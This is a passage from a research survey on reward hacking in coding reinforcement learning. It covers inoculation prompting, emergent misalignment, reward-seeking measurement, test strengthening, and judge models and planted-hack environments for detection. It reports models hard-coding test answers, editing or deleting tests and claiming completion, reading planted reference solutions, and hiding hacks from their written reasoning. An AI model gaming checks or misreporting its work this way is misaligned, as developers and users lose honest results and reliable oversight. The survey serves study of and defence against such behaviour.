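The researchers also tried the opposite, inoculation prompting. During training, the prompt says that the model can override the test and pass, and the developer removes this permission when the model is in use. This is meant to make the model associate hacking with the permission, so that it behaves normally when the permission is absent. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B hacked in nearly every attempt with the permission and almost never without it. However, a model that hacks throughout training gets little practice at the real task. Honest success dropped early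 in training and only partly recovered.

Removing the hacks depends on the exact true reward that Countdown-Code provides. On a repository task, a developer has only imperfect ways of finding hacks. The next experiment also shows that a dataset with no hacks can still teach a model to hack.

### Learning to hack from honest answers

In a 2025 study, training GPT-4o-mini only on honest answers still made it hack more. The study used short coding problems whose prompts included the tests. One of the tests expected a wrong result, so a program had to special-case it to pass them all.

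1. The researchers told the model in its system prompt (the standing instructions at the start of a conversation) to pass the tests even if it had to special-case. A judge model classed 28% of the resulting answers as hacks.
2. They drew ten answers to each problem, selected one that was not a hack, and dropped the problem's answer if it was still a hack. They also inspected the final dataset by hand.
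3. They fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on these honest answers, in one case with the instruction to special-case and in another without it.
4. They tested both versions on new problems of the same kind.

The model trained with the instruction hacked less than before, but the model trained without it hacked more, almost as much as a model trained in the ordinary way on only hacks.

This probably happened because the instruction had affected the reasoning as well as the answers. One problem asked for the smallest of three numbers, but its test wrongly listed 20 as the correct output for the inputs 10, 20 and 0. The model's reasoning identified the error and considered adding a condition to work around it, but the model then wrote the correct function. Half of the reasoning in the training set mentioned the tests, 32% included a stated intention to pass them, and 20% pointed out that one was wrong.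 Once the researchers removed the instruction, the examples taught the model to reason about satisfying the tests without being asked. Rationalised examples have the same mismatch between the generator's prompt and the student's, although the measured effect in that case was lower accuracy.

Another possible explanation was subliminal learning, in which a model can pick up traits from text written by a copy of itself even when the text seems unrelated to those traits. To test for this, the researchers trained other OpenAI models on GPT-4o-mini's answers. All of them hacked more when trained on data without the instruction than on data with it, so the visible reasoning must account for part of the effect. But the effect was strongest in GPT-4o-mini, so subliminal learning may have added to it.

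One critic suggested that the filter could have selected for hacking. When a model inclined to cheat can do so easily, it cheats and the filter removes the answer, so the answers that survive include those from problems with no good way to special-case, where the model could only talk about cheating. The researchers replied that, with ten answers to choose from, they could usually find an honest one even for problems where the model often hacked. This weakens the objection but doesn't remove it, since they did not repeat the experiment without the reasoning that mentions tests.

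Other readers thought the result unsurprising. Earlier experiments had produced bad behaviour from perfectly labelled data, though their training and test tasks differed. One reader said this experiment had a similar difference, because the researchers filtered the answers in training but not at test time. The researchers agreed that it was not very surprising that a more innocent prompt increased hacking, but they were surprised that this effect outweighed a training set in which every final answer was honest.

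They also say that this is almost certainly not why the leading models hack, and they saw the effect only on these coding problems and a multiple-choice version of them. Few developers would tell a generator to special-case the tests, but developers often remove instructions from training data, as with the hinted trajectories for repository tasks. A prompt that heavily stresses passing the tests might therefore have a weaker effect of the same kind.

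### From hacked tests to wider misconduct

A model that learns to cheat on tests might also behave badly in other ways. *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL* (MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) studies models trained in coding environments that rewarded hacks. Emergent misalignment is broad misbehaviour that results from narrow training. According to a summary by Khalifa and colleagues, Claude models that had learned to hack coding benchmarks later pretended to share their developers' aims, cooperated with malicious users and sabotaged safety-related code.

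If cheating spreads because the model has learned to see itself as breaking the rules, presenting hacks as permitted might stop the spread. Inoculation prompting relies on a similar idea, but the Countdown-Code experiment measured only hacking, not wider misconduct. Jose and Stastny (2026) instead tried to change a model's beliefs by training it on documents that described reward hacking as acceptable. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (Khursheed, Morris and Roger, 2026) reports that this did not prevent emergent misalignment once the model learned to hack. Permission in each task's prompt may work better than a general belief that hacking is fine, but these two experiments are too different to show that.

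Khursheed and colleagues tested whether training in good conduct protects a model that is later rewarded for hacks. They taught OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b a set of rules, including to be honest and never to game an evaluation. The training used synthetic documents about the rules, then examples of obeying them, and finally reinforcement learning in which a judge model rewarded answers that obeyed them. They then trained the original model and two of the rule-trained versions in coding environments that rewarded hacks.

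The researchers measured the result with ImpossibleBench, a set of coding tasks whose tests contradict the instructions, so a program can pass only by hacking. On the tasks based on LiveCodeBench, the original model's hacking rate rose from 3% to 38%. The rule-trained models also learned to hack, and they hacked no less when the researchers devoted about a quarter of the training to rewarding answers that followed the rules. The rules had more effect on short writing tasks that state how the scoring can be exploited, such as a thank-you note scored by counting words like "grateful". On those tasks, the rule-trained models still hacked about half as often as the original model.

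The rule-trained models' hacks were also harder to catch. On the ImpossibleBench tasks based on SWE-bench, three judge models detected fewer of them than of the original model's hacks, apparently because the rule-trained models hacked on tasks where hacks are less obvious. Khursheed and colleagues cite a similar result from Colognese and Ward (2026), in which models trained against cheating were more likely to leave their hacks out of their written reasoning.

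Learning to hack did not lead to general misconduct. Severe emergent misalignment stayed near zero in every model, and harmful actions in a simulated workplace became only slightly more common. One of the two rule-trained models lied more often on a test of factual honesty, but ordinary reinforcement learning on SWE-smith bugs also increased lying, so the hacks may not have been the cause. The coding environments came from Yudelson, Ivanov and Greenblatt (2026), who had also reported reward hacking without severe misalignment.

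These results show that learning to hack does not always make a model misbehave more broadly. They do not refute the Anthropic study, which used different models and environments. Khursheed and colleagues studied only one model, with 20 billion parameters, and trained only a small set of weights added to it.

### Models that hardly learn to hack

Some models are slow to learn hacking. For *Investigating reward hacking*, the non-profit research group EleutherAI created roughly 750 coding problems with 26 kinds of flaw in their verifiers. With one flaw, the verifier accepts any program that contains a certain comment. With another, the program can alter the inputs before the verifier works out the expected outputs. A secure verifier also checks each program, and the difference between the two rewards measures hacking.

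The researchers trained Qwen 3 models with 8 and 14 billion parameters and tried many versions of reinforcement learning. Unless the prompt told the models to look for hacks, they learned to hack very slowly or not at all. In one run, the difference between the two rewards grew about five times more slowly than the reward, and much of that growth came from genuine attempts with bugs that the weaker verifier missed.

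In a second experiment, they fine-tuned models on 371 examples of 13 kinds of exploit and tested them on the other 13 kinds. When the prompt asked for hacks, Qwen 3 32B and gpt-oss-20b each found about 35% of the exploits. When it did not, gpt-oss-20b still used about 25% of them, but Qwen 3 32B used less than 5%.

In Countdown-Code, by contrast, Qwen3-8B ended up hacking in over 96% of its attempts, but only after fine-tuning on examples of a hack that works on every problem. Without those examples, it did not learn to hack there either. In EleutherAI's environment, a model has to find the exploits itself, and an exploit that works against one verifier usually fails against another. Together, the two studies suggest that hacking spreads fastest when the training data already contains a hack that works on many tasks.

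### Learning what the grader rewards

A model might also find a more general strategy called reward-seeking, which means working out what the grader will reward and providing it. This differs from reward hacking. *Alex Meinke's Shortform* (Meinke, 2026) gives the example of a reward-seeking model that could hard-code the test results but writes an honest program because it expects a grader to notice. A model could also hack without seeking reward, for example by skipping difficult tests out of habit and never reasoning about the reward.

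Reward-seeking is therefore difficult to see from the code alone. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, measured it by changing what a model believes about its grader:

1. They wrote synthetic documents, such as news articles and textbooks, that describe a grader that rewards list comprehensions (a compact way of writing a loop in Python) and users who prefer ordinary loops.
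2. They fine-tuned one copy of the model on these documents and another copy on documents with the two preferences swapped.
3. They gave both copies the same coding tasks and counted how often each used list comprehensions.

The measure is

grader gap = rate when the grader prefers comprehensions − rate when the users prefer them.

Each copy has to choose between the grader and the users, so a model that writes more comprehensions only because it has read about them will do so in both copies, and the gap will stay near zero. A model that follows the grader has a large positive gap.

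Højmark and colleagues applied this to several stages of one training run of OpenAI's o3, before any safety training. The gap tended to grow as reinforcement learning went on, whether the documents set the grader against users or against OpenAI's leadership. It stayed small when they compared two authorities other than the grader. They also replaced coding style with a choice between honesty and finishing the task. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a tool it needed. The later version's honesty depended much more on what it believed the grader would reward.

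The method was also checked on a version of gpt-oss-120b that Redwood Research, an AI safety non-profit, had trained to hack. This version's average gap was 86 points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model. A version of Kimi K2.5 that had learned hacking less thoroughly changed much less. Training on hacks can therefore increase reward-seeking, at least in one model.

The evidence that ordinary reinforcement learning does the same is less settled. The o3 results come from one run. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried to repeat them on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after RLVR, and did not find the effect.

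There is a theoretical reason to expect reward-seeking when training covers many kinds of task. *Physics of RL* sets out a simple model in which each attempt either reasons about the reward or does not. If a share *p* of the attempts do so and earn *a* on average, while the others earn *b*, then

average reward = *pa* + (1 − *p*)*b*.

The push towards reward-seeking, measured on the log-odds of *p*, is proportional to *p*(1 − *p*)(*a* − *b*). It is weak at first if reward-seeking is rare, and it falls to zero if the model gets good enough at the task itself that *b* rises to equal *a*.

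A skill learned for one repository may be of little use in another, but a habit of working out what the grader rewards could help in all of them. Each added environment then strengthens the same habit, which can come to dominate before the separate skills develop. The rarer the habit is at the start, the more environments this takes. The same argument fits the spread of hacks. In Countdown-Code, every problem rewarded the same edit to the test file, whereas most gaps in MBPP's tests could be exploited on only one task.

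Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) presents a more general framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common, and tests it on several models and training methods. Apollo hopes such measurements will let researchers test the arguments about why traits spread, most of which are still qualitative.

The conclusion *Physics of RL* draws about varied training depends on assuming that reasoning about the reward helps from the start and transfers at least as well as ordinary skill. One reader objected that working out what a grader rewards may be useless to a model without the skill to produce it, in which case training would not favour this reasoning. Transfer probably also depends on the model. In EleutherAI's fine-tuning experiment, gpt-oss-20b and Qwen 3 32B trained on the same examples, but gpt-oss-20b generalised hacking to new kinds of exploit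 and Qwen 3 32B hardly did.

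## Writing stronger tests and checking them by execution

When wrong programs pass a task's tests, a developer can add tests that reject them. In several experiments this improved the trained model, and language models can now write most of the tests. But the tests they write are often faulty. A new test may reject correct programs or accept the wrong program it was meant to catch, so developers run each one on programs they already know to be right or wrong.

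### Where new tests come from

Random inputs miss many errors. He et al. give the example of a contest problem about a tree, a branching structure that grows from a single root, in which the program must add up the distances from every point to the root. A slow program walks each path step by step, so its running time grows with the number of points times the depth of the tree. Random trees are shallow, so the slow program finishes in time. It fails only on a large, deep tree, such as one long chain.

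Their HARDTESTGEN method produces four kinds of input:

- A model writes ten small inputs directly, imitating the examples in the problem.
- A model writes a program that generates random inputs of the permitted types and sizes.
- If the possible answers fall into categories, such as yes and no, the model instead writes a generator for each category. Otherwise nearly every random input might have the same answer.
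- The model describes flawed solutions, works out where they would fail, and writes generators for those cases.

Models have trouble writing a large valid input directly, but they can write a program that produces one. Large inputs matter because they reveal which programs are too slow. Of the programs that pass the tests in the older CodeContests collection, 46% give correct answers but are too slow for the contests' own tests.

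A mutation testing tool makes copies of the reference solution, called mutants, that each contain a small error. If a mutant passes every test, the tests do not check the part that the tool changed. In the leap-year function, changing 400 to 200 produces a mutant that passes all three tests. A test on the year 1800 would catch both this mutant and the program `return year % 4 == 0`. A test on 1900 would catch that program but miss the mutant, which gets 1900 right.

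In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) apply a similar idea to repository tasks. They write tests for code that the existing tests do not cover, then create plausible but wrong patches to find what the tests still miss. They strengthened the tests for 50.2% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified. The new tests rejected 19.78% of the previously passing patches from the top 30 agents, and the leading agent's score fell from 78.80% to 62.20%.

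Small edits to a correct program do not reproduce every shortcut. For example, `return year in (2000, 2024)` is unlike any simple mutant, and it also passes the test on 1800. An attacker told to pass the tests without solving the task is more likely to write such a program, and the developer can then add a test that rejects it. On Terminal-Bench, the attack-and-repair loop from Zhong and colleagues reduced a stronger model's success rate from 39% to 17% when it attacked without hints.

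### From a weak test to a useful one

An issue in the plotting library seaborn shows how a new test can expose a wrong patch. The issue concerns PolyFit, which fits a curve to pairs of x and y values and should handle missing data. In *UTBoost*, Yu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) found that the benchmark's test used only data in which both x and y were missing.

One agent's patch removed the missing values from x and y separately, then raised an error if different numbers of values remained. If one of ten points lacks both its values, nine x values and nine y values remain, so the patch works. If the point lacks only its x value, nine x values and ten y values remain, and the patch raises an error.

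| Data | Reference solution | Agent's patch |
|---|---|---|
| Both values missing (original test) | Passes | Passes |
| Only x missing (new test) | Passes | Fails |

The new test meets the rule that a test counts only if the reference solution passes it and the wrong patch fails it. This rule excludes tests that both programs fail, which probably contain a mistake, and tests that both pass, which do not detect the error.

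Yu and colleagues had GPT-4o write tests for SWE-bench Verified, and two researchers reviewed each case where a patch and the reference behaved differently. They found weak tests in 26 of the 500 tasks. The new tests rejected 92 of the 584 patches that had passed those tasks. The paper reports 345 wrong patches across two versions of SWE-bench, but some of these had passed only because the benchmark incorrectly parsed test names in its output.

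### What happens without both runs

Rajan tried to repair 11 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, eight of which were actually hackable. A model wrote tests to block the wrong patches, and a judge model read each test and assessed whether it would work. In the first version, the judge rated seven of the eight hackable tasks as repaired. Rajan then ran the tests and confirmed only one of the seven repairs.

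In a later version, Rajan ran every new test on the reference solution before passing it to the judge. Of the 105 tests that gave a clear result, 65 (61.9%) failed on the reference. Six faulty tests from the first version, examined more closely, each contained a specific mistake. One checked that a Django function decoded HTML symbols, although the function is meant to encode them. Another passed the same argument to a function twice.

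Over four versions of the procedure, the judge claimed 92 times that a test blocked a wrong patch. Rajan could check 61 of these claims by running the test on both programs.

| Result of running the test | Claims |
|---|---|
| Reference passed and wrong patch failed, so the claim was right | 31 |
| Reference failed | 14 |
| Both passed | 16 |

Running the tests on the reference alone would remove the 14 that the reference failed, but not the 16 that both programs passed. In the three versions that included this check, the judge was still wrong in 16 of 42 cases.

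A test result is also useful only if the developer ran the test on the intended program. In those three versions, the test writer worked against the wrong patches because a later run had overwritten the file that stored the right ones. Another script applied the parts of a patch that fitted, dropped the rest and ran the tests anyway. Neither fault produced an error message. Rajan now makes the script stop if a patch does not apply in full, and recommends counting any check that crashes or does not run as a failure.

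Using both runs, Rajan obtained working tests for 290 of the 324 wrong fixes in SWE-agent-LM-32B's training data. The earlier experiment repaired only one task out of seven, but its standard was stricter. A task counted as repaired only if the new tests blocked every wrong patch for it, whereas each of the 290 tests had to block just one.

A test written to catch one wrong patch may also catch others. Rajan wrote tests for 12 wrong patches to eight tasks in DeepSWE, then ran them on all 437 passing patches for those tasks. The tests rejected the original 12 and 19 more. Nobody has reviewed the 19, so some may be valid solutions that the new tests wrongly reject.

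### Writing tests for a particular attempt

The audit by Yao and colleagues, which found 34.4% of passing attempts wrong, relies on the same rule. They describe three sets of behaviour, each contained in the next:

tested behaviour ⊆ required behaviour ⊆ the reference solution's behaviour.

A wrong patch can pass if the tests don't check the requirement it violates. A test based only on the reference solution may instead check behavior the task does not require, such as the exact wording of an error message, so the audit takes its requirements from the task description.

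One task required a way to assign values to selected positions in an array. A patch copied the values one at a time, which passed the official tests because the values came from a separate array. The audit included a test that assigned an array to itself in reverse order. With the array [1, 2, 3], the patch overwrites the 3 before copying it, so the result is [1, 2, 1] instead of [3, 2, 1].

Such a mistake is hard to predict without seeing the patch. On three of the five benchmarks, Yao and colleagues compared less resource-intensive methods with their full audit, which examines every passing attempt separately.

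| Method | Share of the full audit's rejections it also found | Share of its own rejections that the full audit confirmed |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-ABS, without seeing any attempts | 9.9% | 50.4% |
| Tests from the task description, without seeing any attempts | 13.4% | 49.3% |
| Description tests, plus audits of a few attempts per task, with the resulting tests run on all the others | 72.4% | 49.2% |

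Reusing tests from a few audits cost about 15% as much as the full audit, but about half of the attempts that the reused tests rejected had passed the full audit. Yao and colleagues attribute this mainly to vague task descriptions. A developer who used these tests as a reward would probably penalise many acceptable programs, even though the reference solution passes every test. The low agreement for SWE-ABS also suggests that some of the 19.78% of patches it rejected on SWE-bench Verified may be valid alternatives, though this comparison did not include that benchmark.

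### Testing the tests on many patches

The two-sided rule compares only one correct program with one incorrect one. *SWEPatchTest* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used 619 repository tasks, with an average of about 45 correct patches and 89 incorrect ones per task. It had 12 coding agents write tests for every task and ran those tests on all the patches.

| Model writing the tests | Tests fail on the bug and pass on the reference | Wrong patches rejected | Right patches accepted | Tasks with every verdict right |
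|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-sol | 59.29% | 88.57% | 50.20% | 9.21% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 65.11% | 83.74% | 62.19% | 7.92% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 68.17% | 85.91% | 66.76% | 7.11% |

The first column of results shows how often the tests met a form of the two-sided rule, with the unrepaired code as the wrong program. GPT-5.6-sol's tests met it on 59.29% of the tasks, but they accepted every right patch and rejected every wrong one on only 9.21%, the best result of any agent. This second measure is strict, since one error among about 130 patches fails a task, and the researchers had left out the easiest tasks. Rejecting half the right patches would matter more in training, because each rejection is a false negative.

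Some of these errors are disagreements about details that the issue does not specify. For example, an issue for the web server Caddy does not mention the order of some network addresses or whether an empty setting should cause an error. GPT-5.6-sol's test ignored the order and required the error, while the official tests checked the order and did not require the error. Lu and colleagues label a patch as correct if it passes the official tests, so their results also depend on arbitrary details in those tests.

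### Training models to write tests

Lu and colleagues then used these results to choose test-writing trajectories for fine-tuning a 30-billion-parameter model. They trained one version on trajectories whose tests accepted the reference, and another on trajectories whose tests also classified many other patches correctly. With equal amounts of data, the second method raised the share of right patches accepted from 43.98% to 50.27%, and the share of wrong ones rejected from 59.00% to 64.37%. The model's bug-repair rate on SWE-bench Verified rose only slightly, from 69.47% to 70.24%.

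Reinforcement learning can reward good tests directly. Mohsin, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Agents to Code Reliably*, have the model write both a patch and a test for it. They make altered versions of the patch and add the patches from the model's other attempts at the task. They keep only the programs that fail the official tests, then score the new test:

test score = share of these wrong programs caught + bonus − penalty.

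The bonus is 0.5 if the test catches all the wrong programs. The penalty is 0.5 if the test accepts the model's own patch when that patch is wrong, and 0.25 if it rejects the patch when it is right. A test that catches four of five wrong programs but accepts a wrong patch gets 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3. The reward for a correct patch is larger than anything the model can gain from its tests, so the model never gets more reward by writing good tests for a wrong patch than by solving the task.

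By this formula, a test that rejects every wrong program but also rejects the model's correct patch still scores 1.25 out of 1.5. That could have taught the model to write tests that reject almost everything, but it did not. On a fixed set of patches, the model's tests rejected 73.0% of the wrong ones before reinforcement learning and 87.4% after it, and they also accepted more of the right ones. Over both stages of training, the share of accepted patches that were right rose from 26.8% to 41.7%, so most accepted patches were still wrong.

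*Ockhamareto* (2026) trains a small model to catch more mutants with fewer tests. On HumanEval+, it caught 81.6% of the mutants with about three tests, while an earlier method caught 74.5% with about five. On contest problems, it caught 44.6% of real wrong submissions. The two results aren't directly comparable because the problems differ, but a high score on mutants doesn't guarantee that a test suite will catch most real mistakes.

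### Tests that reject correct programs

Tests written by people also reject correct programs. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that its model o3 did not solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task. They found serious flaws in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of them:

- In 35.5% of the tasks, the tests required a particular implementation. One test imported a function called `get_annotation`, a name that the issue never mentions.
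- In 18.8%, the tests checked behaviour that the description did not request. A SymPy fix had resolved three issues, but the description covered only one while the tests covered all three.
- The remaining 5.1% had other problems.

OpenAI audited tasks that models often failed, so 59.4% is not an estimate for the whole benchmark. The flawed tasks OpenAI found make up about 16% of all 500, but 362 tasks were not audited.

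Overly strict tests can also reward a model for remembering the reference solution. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible to solve from the description alone. One task required a new Django parameter called `edit_only`, and in its reasoning the model recalled which version of Django had introduced it. In reinforcement learning, such a test would reward this attempt and reject a sound solution that gave the parameter another name.

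OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the 731 tasks in SWE-bench Pro are broken. A review by models and researchers identified 200, and a separate review by engineers identified 249. Tests that checked too little were the main problem in 4.1% of all tasks according to the first review, and in 9.4% according to the engineers.

Developers who generate tests automatically need rules for discarding bad ones. In work by He and colleagues, a model writes a program that checks whether each input obeys the problem's rules. The researchers then run up to eight human solutions on the inputs and use the outputs as expected answers only if two solutions agree on more than 90% of the inputs. About a quarter of the problems allow several correct outputs, such as the same items in a different order, so those problems also need a special function to compare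 answers.

Chambon, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization*, keep a generated test only if human solutions agree on its output. They also drop tests that cause too many crashes or timeouts. When a supposedly correct solution fails a new test, either the test or the solution could be wrong, so they remove doubtful problems as well. Their filters removed more than three quarters of the problems, leaving 2,723 of 12,275. Filtering this heavily is practical only with a large set of problems that each have several human solutions, and a repository task usually has just one reference solution.

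### What 404 hours of repair left undone

For *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, 23 hired engineers spent 404 hours reviewing suspected flaws, but 23 of the 100 tasks that Rajan sampled were still hackable. The list of repairs largely explains why.

| Main problem | Tasks repaired | Tasks discarded |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty grading setup or environment | 228 | 19 |
| Tests require something the instructions do not state | 119 | 22 |
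| Instructions give away part of the solution or tests | 18 | 4 |
| Instructions contradict the tests | 10 | 5 |
| Tests check too little or check incidental details | 1 | 33 |
| Other | 15 | 6 |

Most of the repairs prevented the benchmark from rejecting correct programs. The maintainers usually corrected the instructions, not the tests. A second engineer, who had not seen the reference, then had to follow the new instructions and write a program that passed the hidden tests. This is a good check for unfair tests, but it cannot show that a test is too weak.

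The engineers did not write new tests for tasks that needed them, so the maintainers discarded almost all of those tasks. In one such task, the tests covered only the error cases of a new cache, so a function that always returned "false" passed. A model had looked for such gaps by reading the instructions, tests and reference without running anything, so weak tests that looked adequate could remain.

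Rajan attacked the remaining tasks and obtained a test meeting the two-sided rule for each of the 23 hackable ones. His rate of 23% is well above the 4.1% to 9.4% that OpenAI's reviewers reported before the repairs. The two figures measure slightly different things, because Rajan counted tasks with any gap his attack could exploit, while the reviewers counted only tasks where weak tests were the main problem. Still, the comparison suggests that reading tests misses many gaps that attacking them would reveal.

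### Altering the output instead of the program

Attacks also miss some gaps in graders. Rajan tested the graders for 40 scientific tasks by damaging the reference's output in known ways, such as rescaling numbers, shuffling rows or replacing values. This requires only that output and the grader, not a model.

Of the 40 graders, 35 accepted no clearly wrong output beyond their stated precision. Four accepted outputs with larger errors than they should have allowed. The remaining one checked only the number of rows and the smallest value in each table, so it gave full reward even when the positions of the best results were missing. None of Rajan's attacks had succeeded on these five tasks, probably because the attackers were looking for shortcuts rather than loose limits.

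Rajan fixed four of the five graders. The fifth accepted a map of a physical property with every value multiplied by 1.34. Some mapping methods underestimate the values, so an expert in the field has to decide how large an error is acceptable.

### Limits of the reference solution

The two-sided rule depends on the reference being right. If the reference contains an error, a correct test of the affected behaviour fails on it, and the rule discards the test. If the reference is one of several valid solutions, the rule can keep a test that the others fail. A second solution from someone who has not seen the reference would reveal some of these cases, as it did in the repair of SWE-bench Pro.

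Using many patches does not solve the problem if the patches are still judged by the existing tests. Mohsin and colleagues' method counts a patch as correct if it passes the official tests, even if those tests are weak and the patch is wrong. A model that writes a better test and rejects its own faulty patch then loses 0.25 for a false rejection. The training can therefore teach a model to find errors the official tests already catch, but discourages it from finding the ones they miss.

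## Model judges, held-out tests and penalties

Even strong tests check only what the finished program does. A developer who wants to know how a model passed can give the code, or the whole trajectory, to a judge model. The program `return year in (2000, 2024)` passes all three leap-year tests, but a capable judge model can detect that it contains no rule about leap years.

An agent's trajectory shows more than its code does. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026), a study by the research lab Transluce, describes an agent that had to update a project's integration tests. The agent could not convert one failing test, so it deleted the test and reported the conversion as complete. Running the remaining tests would not reveal the deletion, but the agent's reasoning and edits do.

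A judge can also be wrong, especially when it only reads code that nobody has run. Rajan's judge was right about only half of the repair tests he could check. How well judges detect hacks depends on the kind of work they are judging.

### Three detectors on contest problems

In *EVILGENIE*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) compared judge models with held-out tests and with a check for edited test files. They gave 154 hard contest problems to three coding agents: OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Code with Sonnet 4, and Google's Gemini CLI with Gemini 2.5 Pro. The agents could read and edit both the tests and the script that ran them. The researchers held back 30% of each problem's tests, up to ten, without telling the agents. A person then reviewed the programs that any method had flagged.

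Nine of the problems had faulty tests. The solution to one could be any pair of numbers that met certain conditions. For one input, the tests accepted only (20250126, 1), although any positive whole number in the allowed range could replace 20250126. The agents hard-coded answers on 22% to 44% of these nine problems, compared with 0% to 2.1% of the other 145.

The paper's tables show 14 hacks. Seven passed the visible tests and failed a held-out one, four passed every test, and three failed a visible test. The held-out tests also flagged seven programs that were not hacks. Four were honest attempts that ran too slowly or missed an unusual case. The other three were heuristic solutions, which follow a rule that works on many inputs but not all. One of Claude Code's heuristic solutions searched every possibility for inputs up to 3 and printed 0 for anything larger.

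The held-out tests added little to what the judges found, partly because these tests were a random sample of the same test suite and so had the same gaps. If the suite has no leap-year test for a century year such as 1900, the held-out tests won't have one either. For this reason, three of Claude Code's heuristic solutions passed every visible and held-out test on sound problems. An agent may also hard-code a few cases and write general code for the rest, and such a program can pass most held-out tests. When a program fails a held-out test, the failure does not show whether the agent cheated or made an ordinary mistake.

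This matters less for training than for counting hacks. A reward only has to exclude wrong programs, whatever made them wrong, and a hack that fails a visible test already gets no reward. On the 145 sound problems, the only hack that passed every test was an edit to the test script by Gemini, and the program it submitted was correct. Held-out tests are therefore an easy defence against simple hard-coding, though a weak one against heuristics.

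The check for edited files flagged that edit and five other attempts, all by Gemini. In those five, Gemini had deleted the test files after passing the tests, apparently as routine cleanup. None of the six flagged attempts produced a wrong program.

The judges did best on the sound problems. Given the problem and the finished program, GPT-5 caught every known hack by Codex and Claude Code and raised one false alarm. GPT-4.1 and the older Claude Sonnet 3.5 made no errors. On the nine faulty problems, GPT-5 raised two false alarms and missed two hacks, both involving an incorrect test. The judge had not seen the tests, so a program written to match a wrong expected answer looked like an honest mistake.

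The good results on sound problems are less certain than they look. The comparison included only 12 hacks across both kinds of problem. Reviewers also read mostly programs that at least one detector had flagged, so a hack that every detector missed would usually count as a legitimate solution. Contest programs are also short, and Gabor and colleagues point out that judges in the ImpossibleBench study did substantially worse on repository tasks than on contest problems.

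### Judging trajectories in groups

Longer trajectories are harder to judge. Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian (2026), in *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis*, built a set of 517 conversations between a user and a coding agent, averaging 26 messages. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote them from a list of 54 kinds of hack, and three software engineers checked them. Of these conversations, 268 contain a hack. In one of the 268, the agent raises a time limit instead of making the slow code faster.

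Judges read the conversations either one at a time or in groups of five or ten. The best judge, GPT-5.2, had a detection rate of 45% on single conversations and 63% on groups. The detection rate is not the share of hacks found, although the paper sometimes describes it that way. It is the average of two F1 scores, one for hacked conversations and one for clean ones, where

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

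Precision is the share of conversations flagged by the judge that are hacked, and recall is the share of hacked conversations that it flags. On the whole set, a judge that flagged every conversation would score about 34%, so a score of 45% is poor, and 63% is still far from reliable.

When Opus 4.5 judged conversations one at a time, it raised no false alarms but missed most of the hacks. Its score rose by 34 points when it read ten at a time. Comparison helps because the judge can see what normal work looks like in the clean conversations. Judges were much better at recognising mechanical hacks, such as editing tests, than hacks that depend on context, such as using leaked information.

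When Deshpande and colleagues read a sample of the judges' reasoning, they found three common mistakes. Judges excused a hack because the user had accepted the result, or because the agent had been open about the flaw. They also treated fake or empty implementations as poor engineering rather than as hacks. A model rewarded by such a judge might learn to admit a flaw instead of fixing it.

GRPO already produces several attempts at each task, so a developer could easily show a judge the whole group. But the judges got worse at naming the kind of hack as the share of hacked conversations rose from 10% to 75%. If the same happens in training, the judge will become less reliable as a hack spreads. The conversations in this benchmark also have different scenarios, so comparison may help more or less when a judge sees repeated attempts at one task.

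### Planting a hack and recording its use

A developer can detect cheating without a judge by building a known opportunity to cheat into the environment and recording whether the model takes it. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) calls such an environment hack-verifiable. Because the developer chooses the hacks in advance, a program can check with certainty whether each one occurred.

*Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Roth, Bercovich and Efroni, 2026) added a folder called `admin`, containing the reference solution and the tests, to each of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.1, and used a file monitor to log every access. Each of five models attempted every task once under each of five conditions, one with no extra instruction and four with different warnings. The table gives the share of runs in which the model accessed the planted files.

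| Model | No instruction | "Avoid hacks" | "Avoid using leaks" | "Do not access solutions or tests" | "Do not read `admin`" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 22.7% | 11.8% | 2.3% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.7% | 17.4% | 2.3% | 1.1% | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 34.5% | 15.9% | 5.7% | 0% | 0% |
| GLM-5.2 | 44.9% | 25.0% | 5.7% | 3.4% | 4.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 47.7% | 59.8% | 52.3% | 7.0% | 16.3% |

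(The column headings shorten the instructions.)

The first column probably overstates cheating. A note in the folder is meant to keep models out, but it describes the files without forbidding anyone to read them. In one run without instructions, Opus 5 told the user that it had read the tests, which included a full reference solution, and offered to redo the work without them. Half of the models' first accesses under the general warning also came in the first quarter of the run, when an agent may still be exploring the project. But the log records only the planted hacks, so a model that cheated in another way counts as honest.

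Roth and colleagues consider the general warning the most realistic condition, since a developer who knew about a specific leak would close it. The warning roughly halved the rate for four of the models but did not help with Gemini. In one run, Gemini's reasoning addressed whether using the reference solution would be an exploit and concluded that it was "valid problem-solving".

Naming the folder worked slightly less well for GLM-5.2 and Gemini than forbidding access to solutions and tests in general. The differences are small, but one GLM-5.2 run shows how a narrow rule can fail. After running the solution script, the model reasoned that the instruction forbade only reading the folder's contents.

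*Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) also found that warnings reduce cheating without ending it. The study tested 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks under three prompts. The strictest prompt listed the forbidden behaviour and warned that cheating meant automatic failure. It cut the cheating rate from 33.0% to 8.5%, but four models cheated more when warned. Cheating also shifted from web searches to probing the test infrastructure.

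### Penalising or discarding detected hacks

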